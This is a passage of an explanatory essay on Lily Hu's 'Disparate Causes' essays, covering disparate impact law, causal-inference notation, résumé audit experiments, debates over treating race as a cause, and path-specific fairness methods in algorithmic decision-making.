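# Lily Hu's "Disparate Causes" essays on causal inference and racial discrimination

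## The two essays and the ideas they rely on

"Disparate Causes" is a two-part essay about racial discrimination and causal inference, the branch of statistics for working out what causes what. Lily Hu wrote it in 2019 while a doctoral student in applied mathematics and philosophy at Harvard. LPE Project's *Lily Hu*, a profile from those years, describes her research on how statistical frameworks measure the "causal effect" of social categories such as race. She is now an assistant professor of philosophy at Yale, according to Phenomenal World's *Lily Hu*. In both essays, Hu asks whether we can define racial discrimination as an effect of race. Many social scientists, lawyers and computer scientists assume that we can, but Hu thinks this gets the order of explanation wrong.

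Phenomenal World published the first essay, *Disparate Causes, pt. I*, on October 11, 2019. In it, Hu addresses researchers in algorithmic fairness, which studies how automated decision systems can treat people unjustly, and criticizes the view that a decision is discriminatory when race has a direct effect on it. The standard test for such an effect is an experiment like Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's, in which employers received identical fictitious résumés under white-sounding or Black-sounding names. Hu builds on an article by the legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann to argue that such a test makes sense only if race is a surface trait, one that could differ between two people who are otherwise the same.

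In the second essay, *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (Phenomenal World, October 17, 2019), Hu turns to newer methods that also count some of the indirect ways race affects a decision, such as through the school an applicant attended. Anyone using these methods has to decide which of those indirect effects are unfair and construct a counterpart, an imagined person of another race to compare with the applicant. Hu argues that causal facts cannot settle either choice. People settle them using judgments they already hold about which outcomes are just, so Hu thinks the work on fair procedures should begin with those judgments.

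### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US employment law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. In the familiar kind, disparate treatment, an employer treats someone worse because of race. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to refuse to hire anyone "because of such individual's race" (reprinted in Morenoff 2026, *Title VII's Classification Bar*). The plaintiff has to prove a discriminatory motive, although a court can sometimes infer one from the difference in treatment itself.

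Disparate impact requires no motive. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employer required a high school diploma for its better-paid jobs, and fewer Black workers than white workers had one, proportionally. The Supreme Court held the requirement unlawful because business necessity did not justify it. The doctrine rested on judicial interpretation alone for twenty years, until Congress wrote it into Title VII with the Civil Rights Act of 1991 (Didech 2022, *The Extension of Disparate Impact Theory to White Men*). Its legitimacy is still disputed. Morenoff, an opponent, argues that *Griggs* misread Title VII and that the 1991 Act did not change what Title VII prohibits.

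Hu opens the first Phenomenal World essay by outlining how a disparate impact claim proceeds. A plaintiff sues over a hiring test or similar system and offers initial evidence that it disproportionately hurts racial minorities. The company replies that the test sorts people by characteristics relevant to its legitimate business purposes. The plaintiff must then propose an alternative that has less disparate impact and still serves those purposes. If one exists, the company must adopt it; otherwise, Hu writes, the courts in theory have to decide how to trade the impact off against the business purpose.

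The governing provision is 42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(k), and against its text the sketch has the order right but some of the terms wrong:

- The plaintiff must show that a *particular* employment practice *causes* the disparity, and usually does so through statistical comparisons, as HR Guide's *EEO* explains. An unequal workforce is not enough. If the parts of the employer's decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the plaintiff may treat the whole process as one practice, but must still show that it causes the disparity. Texas has the same rule in its own statute, which FindLaw's *Burden of Proof in Disparate Impact Cases* (2024) reproduces.
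- The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity." That is a stiffer standard than a legitimate business purpose. The Supreme Court had lightened the employer's burden in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Antonio* (1989), and the 1991 Act undid that part of the ruling, HR Guide notes.
- The plaintiff needs an alternative only if the employer succeeds at this. The employer is liable if it refuses to adopt one that qualifies.
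- No balancing step follows. An employer that proves business necessity, and faces no suitable alternative, wins.

The last of these is a mistake on Hu's part, but it does not damage the argument, which does not rely on disparate impact doctrine. It matters more for the fairness literature that Hu describes, where researchers took the idea of a tradeoff between "fairness" and "efficiency" partly from this picture of the law. Under the provision, the cause is the employer's practice and the effect is a gap between groups, whereas the theories that Hu criticizes treat race itself as the cause.

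Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. A 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to drop the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the commission's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. Title VII has not changed, and private plaintiffs can still sue, according to Zheliabovskii's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (2026).

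### From group rates to causal models

Early work in algorithmic fairness borrowed from disparate impact law. Researchers proposed dozens of measures that compare groups. The simplest checks whether a system recommends the same share of Black applicants as of white applicants. But very different causes can produce the same numbers, and no such comparison can tell them apart.

Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973 are the classic case, though they concern sex rather than race. The university admitted about 44 percent of its 8,442 male applicants and 35 percent of its 4,321 female applicants, a gap far too large to be explained by chance. But when Peter Bickel and colleagues looked at individual departments in 1975, the pattern mostly disappeared. Four of the six largest departments admitted women at a higher rate than men, and one of them admitted 82 percent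 of women and 62 percent of men. Women had applied more often to departments that admitted few applicants. These findings don't fully clear the admissions committees of bias, because the data contained nothing on how qualified the applicants were. If the women applying to a department were stronger than the men, equal admission rates there would be a sign of bias.

Hu's first essay gives two reasons why correlations of this sort worried fairness researchers. First, a system can do racial harm through a feature that merely correlates with race, as when lenders used zip codes to shut out Black applicants. Second, a gap in outcomes is itself only a correlation with race, and it might be spurious, produced by some other factor. In that case, researchers thought, a procedure could look discriminatory but be legitimate. So they began to ask whether race influences the decision, which seemed a more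 direct question but one that group rates alone can't answer.

### Potential outcomes

To ask about influence is to ask what would have happened otherwise, and statisticians have a compact way of writing this down. Take a job seeker who may or may not attend a training course. Let Y(1) be the result if she attends and Y(0) the result if she does not, where a result of 1 means that an employer hires her and 0 means that nobody does. These are her two potential outcomes. The causal effect of the course on her is the difference between them:

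Y(1) − Y(0)

The effect of the course is 1 if she would get a job only by taking it, and 0 if she would get one either way.

Nobody ever sees both terms. Write D = 1 if she attends and D = 0 if she stays home. The outcome on record is then

Y = D · Y(1) + (1 − D) · Y(0)

and whichever value D takes, it wipes out one of the two potential outcomes. The missing one is a counterfactual, a fact about what would have happened had something been different. More data about her actual life will not supply it. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

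They get around it by estimating average effects instead. Suppose a coin toss decides which of 2,000 job seekers attend the course. About 1,000 attend and 1,000 don't, and employers hire 300 from the first group and 200 from the second. Because the toss doesn't depend on anything about the job seekers, the groups should otherwise be alike on average, and the estimated average effect is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Researchers still can't tell which individuals were hired because they attended.

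Now let the "treatment" be race, with Y(1) the hiring result if an applicant were white and Y(0) the result if the same applicant were Black. No experimenter can assign race at random, which is why the résumé experiments assign names. The training course has a fairly clear unobserved alternative, the same woman without some weeks of instruction. It is much less clear who a Black applicant would have been as a white person, and whether the grades, school or neighborhood would be the same. Y(1) has no definite meaning until someone answers that question, and most of what Hu says in both essays concerns the answer.

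### Causal diagrams, direct effects and indirect effects

Both essays use causal diagrams rather than this notation. In these diagrams, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, points stand for features and arrows for causal influence. Hu did not address the potential-outcomes framework by name until later work. The two approaches are compatible, because a fully specified model behind a diagram implies a set of potential outcomes for each person. The question of who counts as the other-race version of an applicant therefore comes up in both.

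The simplest diagram for hiring has three points and three arrows. One chain runs

race → qualifications → hiring

and a second arrow goes straight from race → hiring. The arrow from race to qualifications might stand for unequal schooling. The arrow from qualifications to hiring stands for the employer's use of what is on the résumé. The straight arrow covers any response by the employer to race itself, with qualifications already taken into account.

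Behind the arrows there are equations, and a made-up example shows what they do. Say that white applicants have four years of relevant experience and Black applicants three, because of earlier barriers, and that an employer scores each applicant at 10 points per year of experience plus 5 points for being white. A Black applicant scores 30 and a white applicant 45. The total effect of race on the score is 15 points, and it has two parts:

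- The **direct effect** is what remains when we change race and hold the features in between fixed. With experience held at three years, the score goes from 30 to 35, so the direct effect is 5.
- The **indirect effect** is what passes through those features. Leave the employer's response to race as it is for a Black applicant, but raise experience to the four years that a white applicant would have. The score goes from 30 to 40, an indirect effect of 10.

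The parts add up to the total here because the equations are simple. If the employer also gave white applicants more credit for each year of experience, the direct effect would depend on the level at which we held experience fixed, and we could reasonably divide the total in more than one way.

Even if a direct effect corresponds to disparate treatment, an indirect effect is not necessarily innocent. In *Griggs*, the path ran from race through diplomas to jobs, and the employer lost. In the Berkeley case, choice of department occupies the middle position. Women may simply have preferred the crowded fields, or the other departments may have advertised in ways that put women off or had a record of treating them badly. The diagram and the admissions figures are identical in all these cases, so deciding whether the indirect path excuses the gap or is where the wrong took place requires knowledge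 and judgment from outside the diagram. Fairness researchers know this and have tried to build such judgments into the path-specific methods that Hu examines in the second Phenomenal World essay.

### Social constructivism about race and its rivals

All of these diagrams have a point labeled "race," and Hu's objection to them depends on what that point stands for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Race* describes the traditional idea that humanity divides into a few discrete groups, each with its own inherited biological foundation, which is expressed in skin color, hair, bone structure and perhaps behavior. Scientists and philosophers have heavily criticized that idea, and philosophers now disagree about what, if anything, should replace it.

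Social constructivists say that races are real but constituted by social practices, meanings and inequalities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the view that sharply bounded races are socially constructed is widespread. Some constructivists think race is inconceivable without a hierarchy of races, while others think races could exist on equal terms. Skeptics about race argue that there are no races, because the word "race" is supposed to refer to a biological division that does not exist. A third group defends a weaker biological basis for race. They argue that long reproductive isolation may have produced human populations that share clusters of genetic material and physical traits, without sharp boundaries or a racial essence.

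Constructivism can be a claim about history, that social practices *caused* people to sort one another into races, or a claim about what race is, that those practices and inequalities *constitute* race, in that they are part of it. Similarly, the position of the pieces on a chessboard constitutes a checkmate rather than causing it. Hu relies on the second, stronger claim. If worse access to good schools is part of what it is to be Black in the United States, then an arrow from race to schooling connects a thing with one of its own parts, and it is hard to see how that could be an ordinary causal arrow.

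Someone who accepts only the historical claim can keep the arrow. So can someone who thinks of races as populations with shared ancestry, although they would still need to explain how ancestry affects schooling other than through people's responses to it. Even a skeptic could relabel the point "being classified as Black," since teachers and employers do react to that classification.

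## Part one: the direct effect of race and the résumé experiment

### The résumé experiments

The main example in Hu's first essay is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, a 2004 study by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. They sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in reply to about 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, mostly for sales, clerical and customer service work. They usually sent four résumés to each advertisement, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, they randomly assigned a Black-sounding name to one résumé and a white-sounding name to the other.

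According to the philosopher Naftali Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Bertrand and Mullainathan chose the names by combining birth-certificate data with a survey of how people racially identify each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African American names, because respondents did not identify them as such.

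Employers called back about 9.7 percent of the applicants with white names, or roughly one in 10, and 6.5 percent of those with Black names, or roughly one in 15. A stronger résumé raised callbacks by nearly 30 percent for white applicants and by much less for Black applicants.

Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters ran a far larger experiment for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the country's biggest companies. Roughly a quarter of all applications got a response, and Black names lowered the chance of one by 2.1 percentage points. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts. The overall gap is smaller than in the 2004 study, but the two figures don't establish a trend because the employers and jobs were different too.

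Because the qualifications are equal, researchers usually interpret the remaining gap as the direct effect of race.

### Pearl's use of *Carson*

Judea Pearl found this idea in the law. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that dates from 2001, quotes a federal appeals court on the central question in any employment discrimination case. The question is whether the employer would have acted in the same way if the employee's race had been different and nothing else had. Pearl turns this into a formula for the direct effect on a person u:

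Y(x, Z(x\*)) − Y(x\*)

Here x\* is the person's actual race, x is another race, and Z stands for the features between race and the outcome, such as qualifications. The first term is the outcome if we change race to x but leave Z at the value it has under x\*. In the scoring example from the previous section, the first term is 35 points and the second is 30, so the direct effect is 5. Pearl, whose example is sex rather than race, calls the condition that the two terms differ a "direct literal translation" of the court's criterion.

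The Seventh Circuit had a narrower purpose in *Cathy Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation* (1996), which was to explain why a worker can make an initial case of discrimination even when the replacement is of the same race. A white supervisor had fired a white worker, another white worker had taken the job, and the trial judge thought that the replacement's race ruled out even an initial case. The opinion, as published on FindLaw, gives the example of an employer that keeps white workers who rank in the top half of the staff but Black workers only if they rank in the top quarter. A Black worker at the 60th percentile loses the job because of race, and the employer can't undo that by hiring another Black worker later. Hu adds in a footnote to the Phenomenal World essay that legal scholars don't regard the decision as a major one.

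Pearl also overstates what the formula covers, which is at best disparate treatment. The paper requires defendants to prove that race did not directly influence them, but the plaintiff must prove that it did. It also sets aside the effects of race on qualifications and of qualifications on hiring as not being "targets of litigation," but *Griggs* was about that very path.

Still, the counterfactual itself is common in American courts, and it can be very demanding. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, describes a New York case about sting operations in which agents recruited people to rob drug houses that did not exist. None of the 95 defendants in 18 such cases was white. The judge nevertheless refused to order the government to hand over evidence about how it chose its targets, in part because the defendants could not point to a comparable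 white person whom informants had mentioned and agents had passed over. (Kohler-Hausmann was an expert witness in the case.)

### Kohler-Hausmann's objection

The idea of two candidates who are identical except for race makes sense only if race is a detachable trait, like freckles, which a person could have or lack while everything else stayed the same. Social constructivists deny that race is like that, and Kohler-Hausmann adds that people interpret a candidate's schooling, work history and address in light of the candidate's race. This is a deeper problem for treating race as a cause than the familiar objection that nobody can change a person's race. Kohler-Hausmann thinks that objection is only a practical problem, which audit studies get around. The comedian Eddie Murphy also got around it in a 1984 television sketch, in which he put on white makeup and a shopkeeper gave him a free newspaper.

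Kohler-Hausmann shows how this makes experiments harder to design. Say we want a Black and a white applicant to have the same education, so we give both a high school diploma. Schools in Black neighborhoods are worse on average, after a long history of segregation and neglect, and an employer who knows this may discount the Black applicant's diploma. We could instead give the Black applicant a diploma from a well-known, mostly white school, but then the employer may suspect that a racial preference helped the applicant get in. An integrated school isn't a neutral choice either in a city that has few of them. A researcher can defend any of these options, but only by appealing to facts about society and views about fairness.

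Hu's first essay ends with a quotation from this part of the article and misreads it. The quotation describes the "ideal experiment," in which the researcher picks credentials that cancel out the average differences that racial institutions have produced. Hu introduces it as Kohler-Hausmann's proposal for "a way forward," but Kohler-Hausmann is describing what the counterfactual model would require if taken to its logical conclusion, and goes on to reject it. Cancelling out everything that society has attached to race leaves only skin color and similar signs, and an employer who happens to dislike them. Kohler-Hausmann sees no reason why the state should use its powers to fight such a dislike, unless we also have an account of how society came to disfavor those signs and why that is wrong. The misreading leads Hu to introduce the newer fairness methods as an attempt to "answer that call,"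 but Hu's case against those methods doesn't depend on it.

Kohler-Hausmann accepts that audit studies can show discrimination, but not that they do so by isolating race. They persuade us because most people already believe that Black and white applicants with these credentials ought to get the same response. Similarly, if men and women went to job interviews in identical skirts and the men got fewer offers, whether that was sex discrimination would depend on what we think employers may fairly expect people to wear. Kohler-Hausmann therefore calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept," the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for concepts such as cowardice and brutality that both describe an act and judge it.

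### Hu's argument from irrationality

Kohler-Hausmann had already argued that the counterfactual model turns discrimination into a form of irrationality. Hu sharpens the point with a new comparison:

1. Suppose that race is only a surface trait, unconnected to wider social facts. Greg and Jamal have the same résumé, so they are equally qualified, and an employer who keeps choosing Greg is reacting to something irrelevant to the job. What is wrong with the choice is that it is irrational.
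2. If irrationality is the wrong, an experiment that compared Katies with Claires would matter just as much. It might even be more interesting, because a gap between them would be so strange.
3. It does not matter as much. Researchers chose Greg and Jamal for a reason.
4. The reason is that those names stand for whiteness and Blackness, with all the history and culture behind them. So the gap counts as discrimination because of social facts that the surface-trait view leaves out.

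The first step is too quick, because someone who thinks race is a surface trait could still say that the employer acts out of contempt or denies Jamal a fair chance, and that these are wrongs in their own right. This reply doesn't save the surface-trait view, since an employer could also despise Claires, and much the same argument would then apply.

Real employers may often discriminate without being irrational. Some may use a name to guess at the quality of an applicant's schooling, which economists call statistical discrimination. A name could not carry that information if race were unconnected to wider social facts. The example helps Hu because it suggests that discrimination need not be irrational.

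The second step is weaker, because two acts can be wrong in the same way and differ greatly in importance. Jamal may meet the same response from many employers, and from landlords and police officers too, whereas Claire is unlikely to meet it again. A defender of the direct-effect view can use this difference to explain why the Jamal experiment matters more. That explanation uses social facts to measure the harm, not to define discrimination.

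Kohler-Hausmann also makes a legal argument, which is open to a similar reply. American courts demand a much stronger justification for a law that classifies people by race than for one that classifies them by, say, whether they have bunions. If discrimination were simply irrationality, the difference would make no sense. That seems right, but it only explains why the law singles out race. A court can still ask whether race made a difference to a particular decision.

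A more direct reply to the third step is that a Katie and Claire experiment doesn't vary race. (Hu says there might be a "direct effect of race" between the two names, which is confusing because people would take both to be white.) But then the defender has to explain how we know which pairs of names do vary race. Bertrand and Mullainathan had to ask people, and they dropped the name Jerome because of the answers. So a modest version of Hu's conclusion still holds, which is that nobody can design a résumé experiment, or say why its result matters, without knowing a good deal about what race means in the society being studied. It doesn't follow that the experiment fails to detect discrimination.

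The direct-effect view may not have to treat race as a surface trait, since Pearl's formula doesn't specify what race is. Pearl explains the average direct effect of sex as the change in hiring we would expect if employers "were instructed to treat males' applications as though they were females'." A constructivist can make sense of that instruction because it concerns how employers respond to a social status and doesn't require anyone to imagine a man who has always been a woman.

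The formula requires that we can change race while holding the qualifications fixed. If unequal schooling is part of what race is, then an experiment that holds schooling fixed varies only some of what makes up race. A defender of the experiment can accept this and say that it measures how employers respond to the part of race that a name conveys. We then need a reason to count only that response as discrimination. The obvious reason is that employers are responsible for their own reactions but not for the schools. This is plausible, but it is a judgment about responsibility, and we can't derive it from the causal diagram.

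### Perceived race as the treatment

James Greiner and the statistician Donald Rubin take a similar approach in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011). Rubin had long held that a cause must be something that we could, at least in principle, do to the unit under study, which seems to exclude a person's race. Greiner and Rubin's solution, as Kohler-Hausmann explains it, is to study the employer instead of the applicant. The treatment is then the employer's perception of the applicant's race, which an experimenter can vary. It occurs when the employer first perceives the applicant's race, so researchers may hold fixed whatever happened earlier. Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that this approach requires "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events."

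Kohler-Hausmann replies that this only moves the detachable trait into the employer's head. The employer would have to see two candidates as the same person apart from race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, develop the reply with the example of a prosecutor who decides whether to charge people whom the police have arrested. In the standard approach, researchers try to estimate

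E[Y(D = b, X = x) − Y(D = w, X = x)]

Y is 1 if the prosecutor files charges and 0 if not. D is the race that the prosecutor perceives, Black (b) or white (w), and X is everything else in the file, such as prior arrests. E means the average over many cases. The expression is the average difference that perceived race makes when the rest of the file stays the same.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to the comma between D and X. They think it suggests that the prosecutor has two separate perceptions, of a race and of a record, when in fact the prosecutor reads the record as the record of a Black or a white person. They cite a 1996 paper by the psychologists Ziva Kunda and Paul Thagard, on which people are more likely to interpret a push as violent when they take the person pushing to be Black. Their revised expression is

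E[Y(D = b DX = bx) − Y(D = w DX = wx)]

DX is a single variable, not D multiplied by X. Its value bx is the file as the prosecutor understands it when the person is Black, and wx is the same file as understood when the person is white. The authors compare this to reading the word "effect," which we read as a whole rather than as an "e" combined with "ffect."

Their clearest example concerns where an arrest took place. A researcher matches two files, one for a Black man and one for a white man, so that both list the arrest in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighborhood in Brooklyn. But a prosecutor may expect to find a Black man there and be surprised to find a white man, so matching the location can make the files differ in how unusual they seem. Similarly, having no earlier arrests may seem more remarkable for someone whose group the police arrest more often.

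As a criticism of the mathematics, this is less serious than it looks. The standard expression doesn't require the effects of D and X to be separate, so it already allows the prosecutor to read the same x in completely different ways for b and w. In a résumé experiment, where names are assigned at random, both expressions also lead to the same estimate, which is the gap in callbacks between identical résumés with different names. Bertrand and Mullainathan's finding that a better résumé helped white applicants more is compatible with both.

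The argument is stronger when applied to what the estimate means. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that researchers often try to measure both the effect of perceiving race and disparate treatment, and assume these are the same. If perceiving someone as Black includes assuming that the person is poorer or has a longer record, researchers who control for income and record remove part of the effect they set out to measure. They may have a good reason to do so, but that reason will be a view about which people deserve equal treatment.

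The choice can reverse a conclusion. Johann Gaebler and colleagues found in 2022 that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged Black and white people at similar rates when the charges, earlier arrests and other details were the same, and took this as evidence that race had a limited effect. Elsewhere, a similar comparison has shown higher charging rates for white people arrested for misdemeanors. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say this isn't discrimination against white people if prosecutors may fairly take into account that heavier policing gives Black people longer records. Many lawyers would answer that weighing a record differently by race is itself disparate treatment. This disagreement is about fairness, so more data on charging would not resolve it.

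Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that researchers credit the method alone for conclusions that also depend on views about race and fair treatment. They don't dispute what Bertrand and Mullainathan or Kline, Rose and Walters concluded about discrimination.

### Names as signals of race

Weinberger defends the résumé experiments without treating race and perceived race as the same thing. Weinberger argues that Greiner and Rubin's approach puts too much weight on who perceived the applicant's race and when. We don't need to know how many people sat on a hiring committee to tell whether it discriminated. And "perceived race" can't simply replace "race" in the causal diagram, because the employer's perception didn't affect the applicant's earlier schooling.

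Weinberger's alternative involves a category C (such as race), a signal S (such as a name), and an outcome Y (such as a callback). Outside the experiment, the signal is reliably correlated with the category. The experimenter changes the signal to what it would probably have been if the category had been different, and sees whether the outcome changes. The name matters only because of what the employer infers from it, so the experiment tests the effect of race rather than the effect of names. This also explains why changing Katie to Claire would not work, since the change doesn't signal a different race.

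An example from Kohler-Hausmann's article makes the dispute easier to follow. On an imaginary island, Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and non-Royals step off the sidewalk to let them pass. Kohler-Hausmann says that a visiting anthropologist could not understand this custom by asking what would happen if only someone's cape and stick changed. Much else would change too, because people would no longer see a Royal coming. To recognize the custom as debasement, the anthropologist has to know what it is to be a Royal on the island.

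Weinberger agrees that the anthropologist needs to know this, but thinks the experiment is still a good one. The anthropologist could give a non-Royal a cape and a stick and see whether people step into the road. If they do, the islanders treat Royals and non-Royals differently on sidewalks. The result won't explain why Royals have their privileges or show whether the custom is wrong, but someone who doubted that the islanders behaved this way would have an answer. The experiment works even though being a Royal is a social construct. A painting's authenticity also has its value by social convention, and we could measure its effect on the price by listing a genuine painting as a forgery.

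This is a convincing answer to the claim that such tests work only if race is a surface trait. Weinberger's suggestion that racial discrimination may require the employer to be right about the applicant's race is harder to accept. On this view, an employer who mistakes a white applicant for Black and then rejects them would not have racially discriminated against them. The legal scholars Angela Onwuachi-Willig and Mario Barnes, whom Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite, take the opposite view. The condition is also awkward for résumé experiments, because fictitious applicants have no race for the employer to be right about. The experiments would then be evidence of how employers treat real applicants, but would not themselves be examples of discrimination. Weinberger's defense of the method does not need this condition.

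Weinberger also sets limits on the method. A name may signal class as well as race to an employer, and signal manipulation cannot separate the two. It works best when a single signal carries the information, as on a résumé. After the first Trump–Clinton debate in 2016, some academics restaged it with a man repeating Hillary Clinton's words and gestures and a woman repeating Donald Trump's. Many people in the audience reacted worse to the male Clinton than they had to the original, and wondered why he smiled so much. Their reaction does not settle whether Clinton's sex had counted against her, because people judge a smile differently in a man and a woman. Perhaps the actor should have smiled less, and changed other things as well. Weinberger concludes that when we can no longer say which signals to change, the question of what sex or race caused has no clear answer.

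## Part two: path-specific effects and the choice of a counterpart

A résumé experiment gives both candidates the same qualifications, so it can't detect unfairness in how the candidates got them. If a hostile school lowered a Black student's grades, an employer who treats equal grades equally will pass the test and carry the school's unfairness into the hiring decision. Computer scientists developed path-specific methods for cases like this. In the second Phenomenal World essay, Hu treats these methods as an improvement on the direct-effect test but argues that they leave the hardest choice open.

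### Removing the unfair effects

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person's race or sex been different along the unfair paths only. To apply this definition, an analyst draws a causal diagram, labels each path from race to the decision as fair or unfair, estimates the effects along the unfair paths and removes them from the decision.

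Hu's example is Jamal, a high school student whose grade point average (GPA) depends on how well he knows the material and also on his race, because his school is hostile to Black students. If we label the path race → GPA → callback unfair, the effect to remove is

E[Y(a, M(a′))] − E[Y(a, M(a))]

Here a is Black, a′ is white, M is GPA, and Y is 1 if the employer calls the applicant back and 0 if not. M(a′) is the GPA that an applicant would have had as a white student. So the first term is the average callback rate if the employer responds to the applicants' race as Black but sees the GPAs they would have had as white students. In the second term, both the response and the GPAs are those of Black applicants. Any direct effect of race on callbacks is present in both terms, and only the difference due to GPA remains. If the rates are 30 and 24 percent, the effect is 6 percentage points. (Chiappa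 and Gillam subtract in the opposite order, which only changes the sign.)

That is an average, but an employer has to decide about one person. In a stripped-down version of Chiappa and Gillam's model, a student's GPA is

M = θ + θₐA + ε

where A is 1 for a Black student and 0 for a white one, θₐ is the effect of race on GPA, and ε is everything particular to the student, including knowledge of the material. The analyst works out ε from the student's actual GPA and then recalculates the GPA without θₐ. If θₐ is −0.2, Jamal's 3.7 becomes 3.9, and what he knows still counts in his favor. An earlier method by Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser averaged over the affected features instead, which threw that individual information away.

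Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2018), in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, extend the approach to sequences of decisions. They discuss a child-abuse hotline whose staff decide which families a caseworker should visit. They think race clearly must not affect that decision directly, but that it may be acceptable for race to affect it through features that predict abuse. They then look for a "fair world," which is the probability distribution closest to the real one among those where every effect labeled unfair is zero or nearly so.

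Their stated aim is to "break the cycle of injustice," but they leave the labels to whoever uses the method, with advice from policymakers, lawyers, bioethicists or the public. Chiappa and Gillam, less cautiously, state that the effect of sex on Berkeley admissions through choice of department is not unfair, a claim the admissions figures alone can't establish.

### Three white counterparts for Jamal

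In Hu's example, Jamal is a junior with a 3.7 GPA at Pomona High School, which is mostly Black. Hu asks who his white counterpart is and offers three candidates. The schools' racial make-up and the GPA gaps are assumptions of the example. To see how much the choice of counterpart matters, suppose the employer calls back exactly those applicants with a GPA of at least 3.85, a rule that is not in Hu's essay. Jamal doesn't get a callback.

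| Counterpart | School | Racial gap added | GPA | Callback? | Verdict on Jamal's treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg | Pomona | None | 3.70 | No | Fair |
| Greg1 | Pomona | Pomona's, 0.20 | 3.90 | Yes | Unfair |
| Greg2 | Diamond Ranch, mostly white | Nationwide, 0.12 | 3.82 | No | Fair |

The employer, the rule and Jamal are the same in every row. Hu adds that we could also use the statewide gap or the gap among juniors, and says that "causal facts" won't help us much in choosing, because each gap is equally well grounded in data.

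That goes a little too far. The Pomona gap compares students at the same school, so it leaves out any effect that race has on which school a student attends. The nationwide gap includes that effect but mixes it with differences in how strictly schools grade. If we decide that hostile treatment inside a school is unfair but that the employer need not make up for unequal access to schools, the Pomona gap is closer to what we want. Neither gap is a causal effect until someone has ruled out other explanations for it. So the facts can narrow the choice, but only after we decide what the employer should make up for.

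The method also requires choosing a baseline group, a choice Hu doesn't mention. Chiappa and Gillam correct everyone to this baseline. With white students as the baseline, Jamal's GPA rises to 3.9 and he gets a callback. With Black students as the baseline, a white Pomona student's GPA falls from 3.9 to 3.7 and he loses his callback. The choice of baseline doesn't affect how the students rank, but with a fixed cut-off it changes how many get callbacks.

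Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, has a general way to write such comparisons:

y(Black, v) − y(white, v′)

Here y is the decision-maker's response, and v and v′ are the two people's other features, which are identical in a résumé experiment but differ in the comparison with Greg2. Leavitt argues that both comparisons are proper causal effects and that a suitably randomized experiment can estimate either. Leavitt reanalyzed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning and found that Hispanic voters favored a Hispanic candidate when the candidates' other traits varied in ways typical of their groups, but had no detectable preference when those traits were equal.

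Leavitt agrees with Hu that choosing between such effects involves a claim about what race is. But Leavitt rejects the premise, attributed to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann among others, that a causal effect of race must hold everything else equal. If Leavitt is right, Greg2 is as legitimate a counterpart as Greg, and constructivists can use the potential-outcomes framework. They would still have to say why a particular comparison is the one that matters for fairness.

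### The circularity argument

Hu's main objection concerns where the labels "fair" and "unfair" come from:

1. We label the paths, run the method and look at the decisions it produces.
2. If the decisions match our view of what a fair procedure would produce, the labels seem right, but only "in a tautological way," because we already held that view.
3. If the decisions don't match, we change the labels until they do.
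4. Either way our judgment about outcomes has settled the matter, and it is unclear what the causal reasoning added.

The third step wrongly assumes that correction runs only one way between principles and judgments about cases. When people saw Berkeley's figures for each department, many of them stopped thinking that the overall gap was unfair, because they thought a committee could fairly admit a smaller share of applicants to a crowded department. Philosophers, following John Rawls, call this mutual adjustment "reflective equilibrium." People test most moral principles this way, so if Hu's argument worked as it stands, it would count against nearly all of them.

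We can also use a model to apply labels from cases where we are confident to cases where we have no view. A company screening 50,000 applicants for a new kind of job may have no idea what share of its callbacks should go to Black applicants, but still be sure that a hostile school shouldn't count against anyone. Hu accepts that causal thinking can "help inform and elucidate some of our normative judgments," which is much weaker than the conclusion of the circularity argument.

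The argument is much stronger on the details of the adjustment. Most people would agree that it is unfair for a hostile school to lower Jamal's grades, but Hu doubts that anyone has convictions about whether to correct for this with a schoolwide, statewide or nationwide gap. With a cut-off of 3.85, the verdict depends on which gap is used. If we have no firm judgment about the adjustment, we can't use one to correct our judgment about the outcome. An analyst who tried several gaps would be tempted to keep the one whose results looked right.

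### Fair paths that lead to a lottery

Labeling causal paths as fair or unfair sometimes has unexpected results. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) imagine a college that sees only applicants' race and test scores. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both applicants' preparation and their test scores. The college accepts the influence of race through preparation, but it labels the path race → opportunities → test score → admission unfair because it may reflect test coaching or cultural bias. It then requires that, among applicants of any given race and score, the share admitted would stay the same if their race were changed only along the unfair path.

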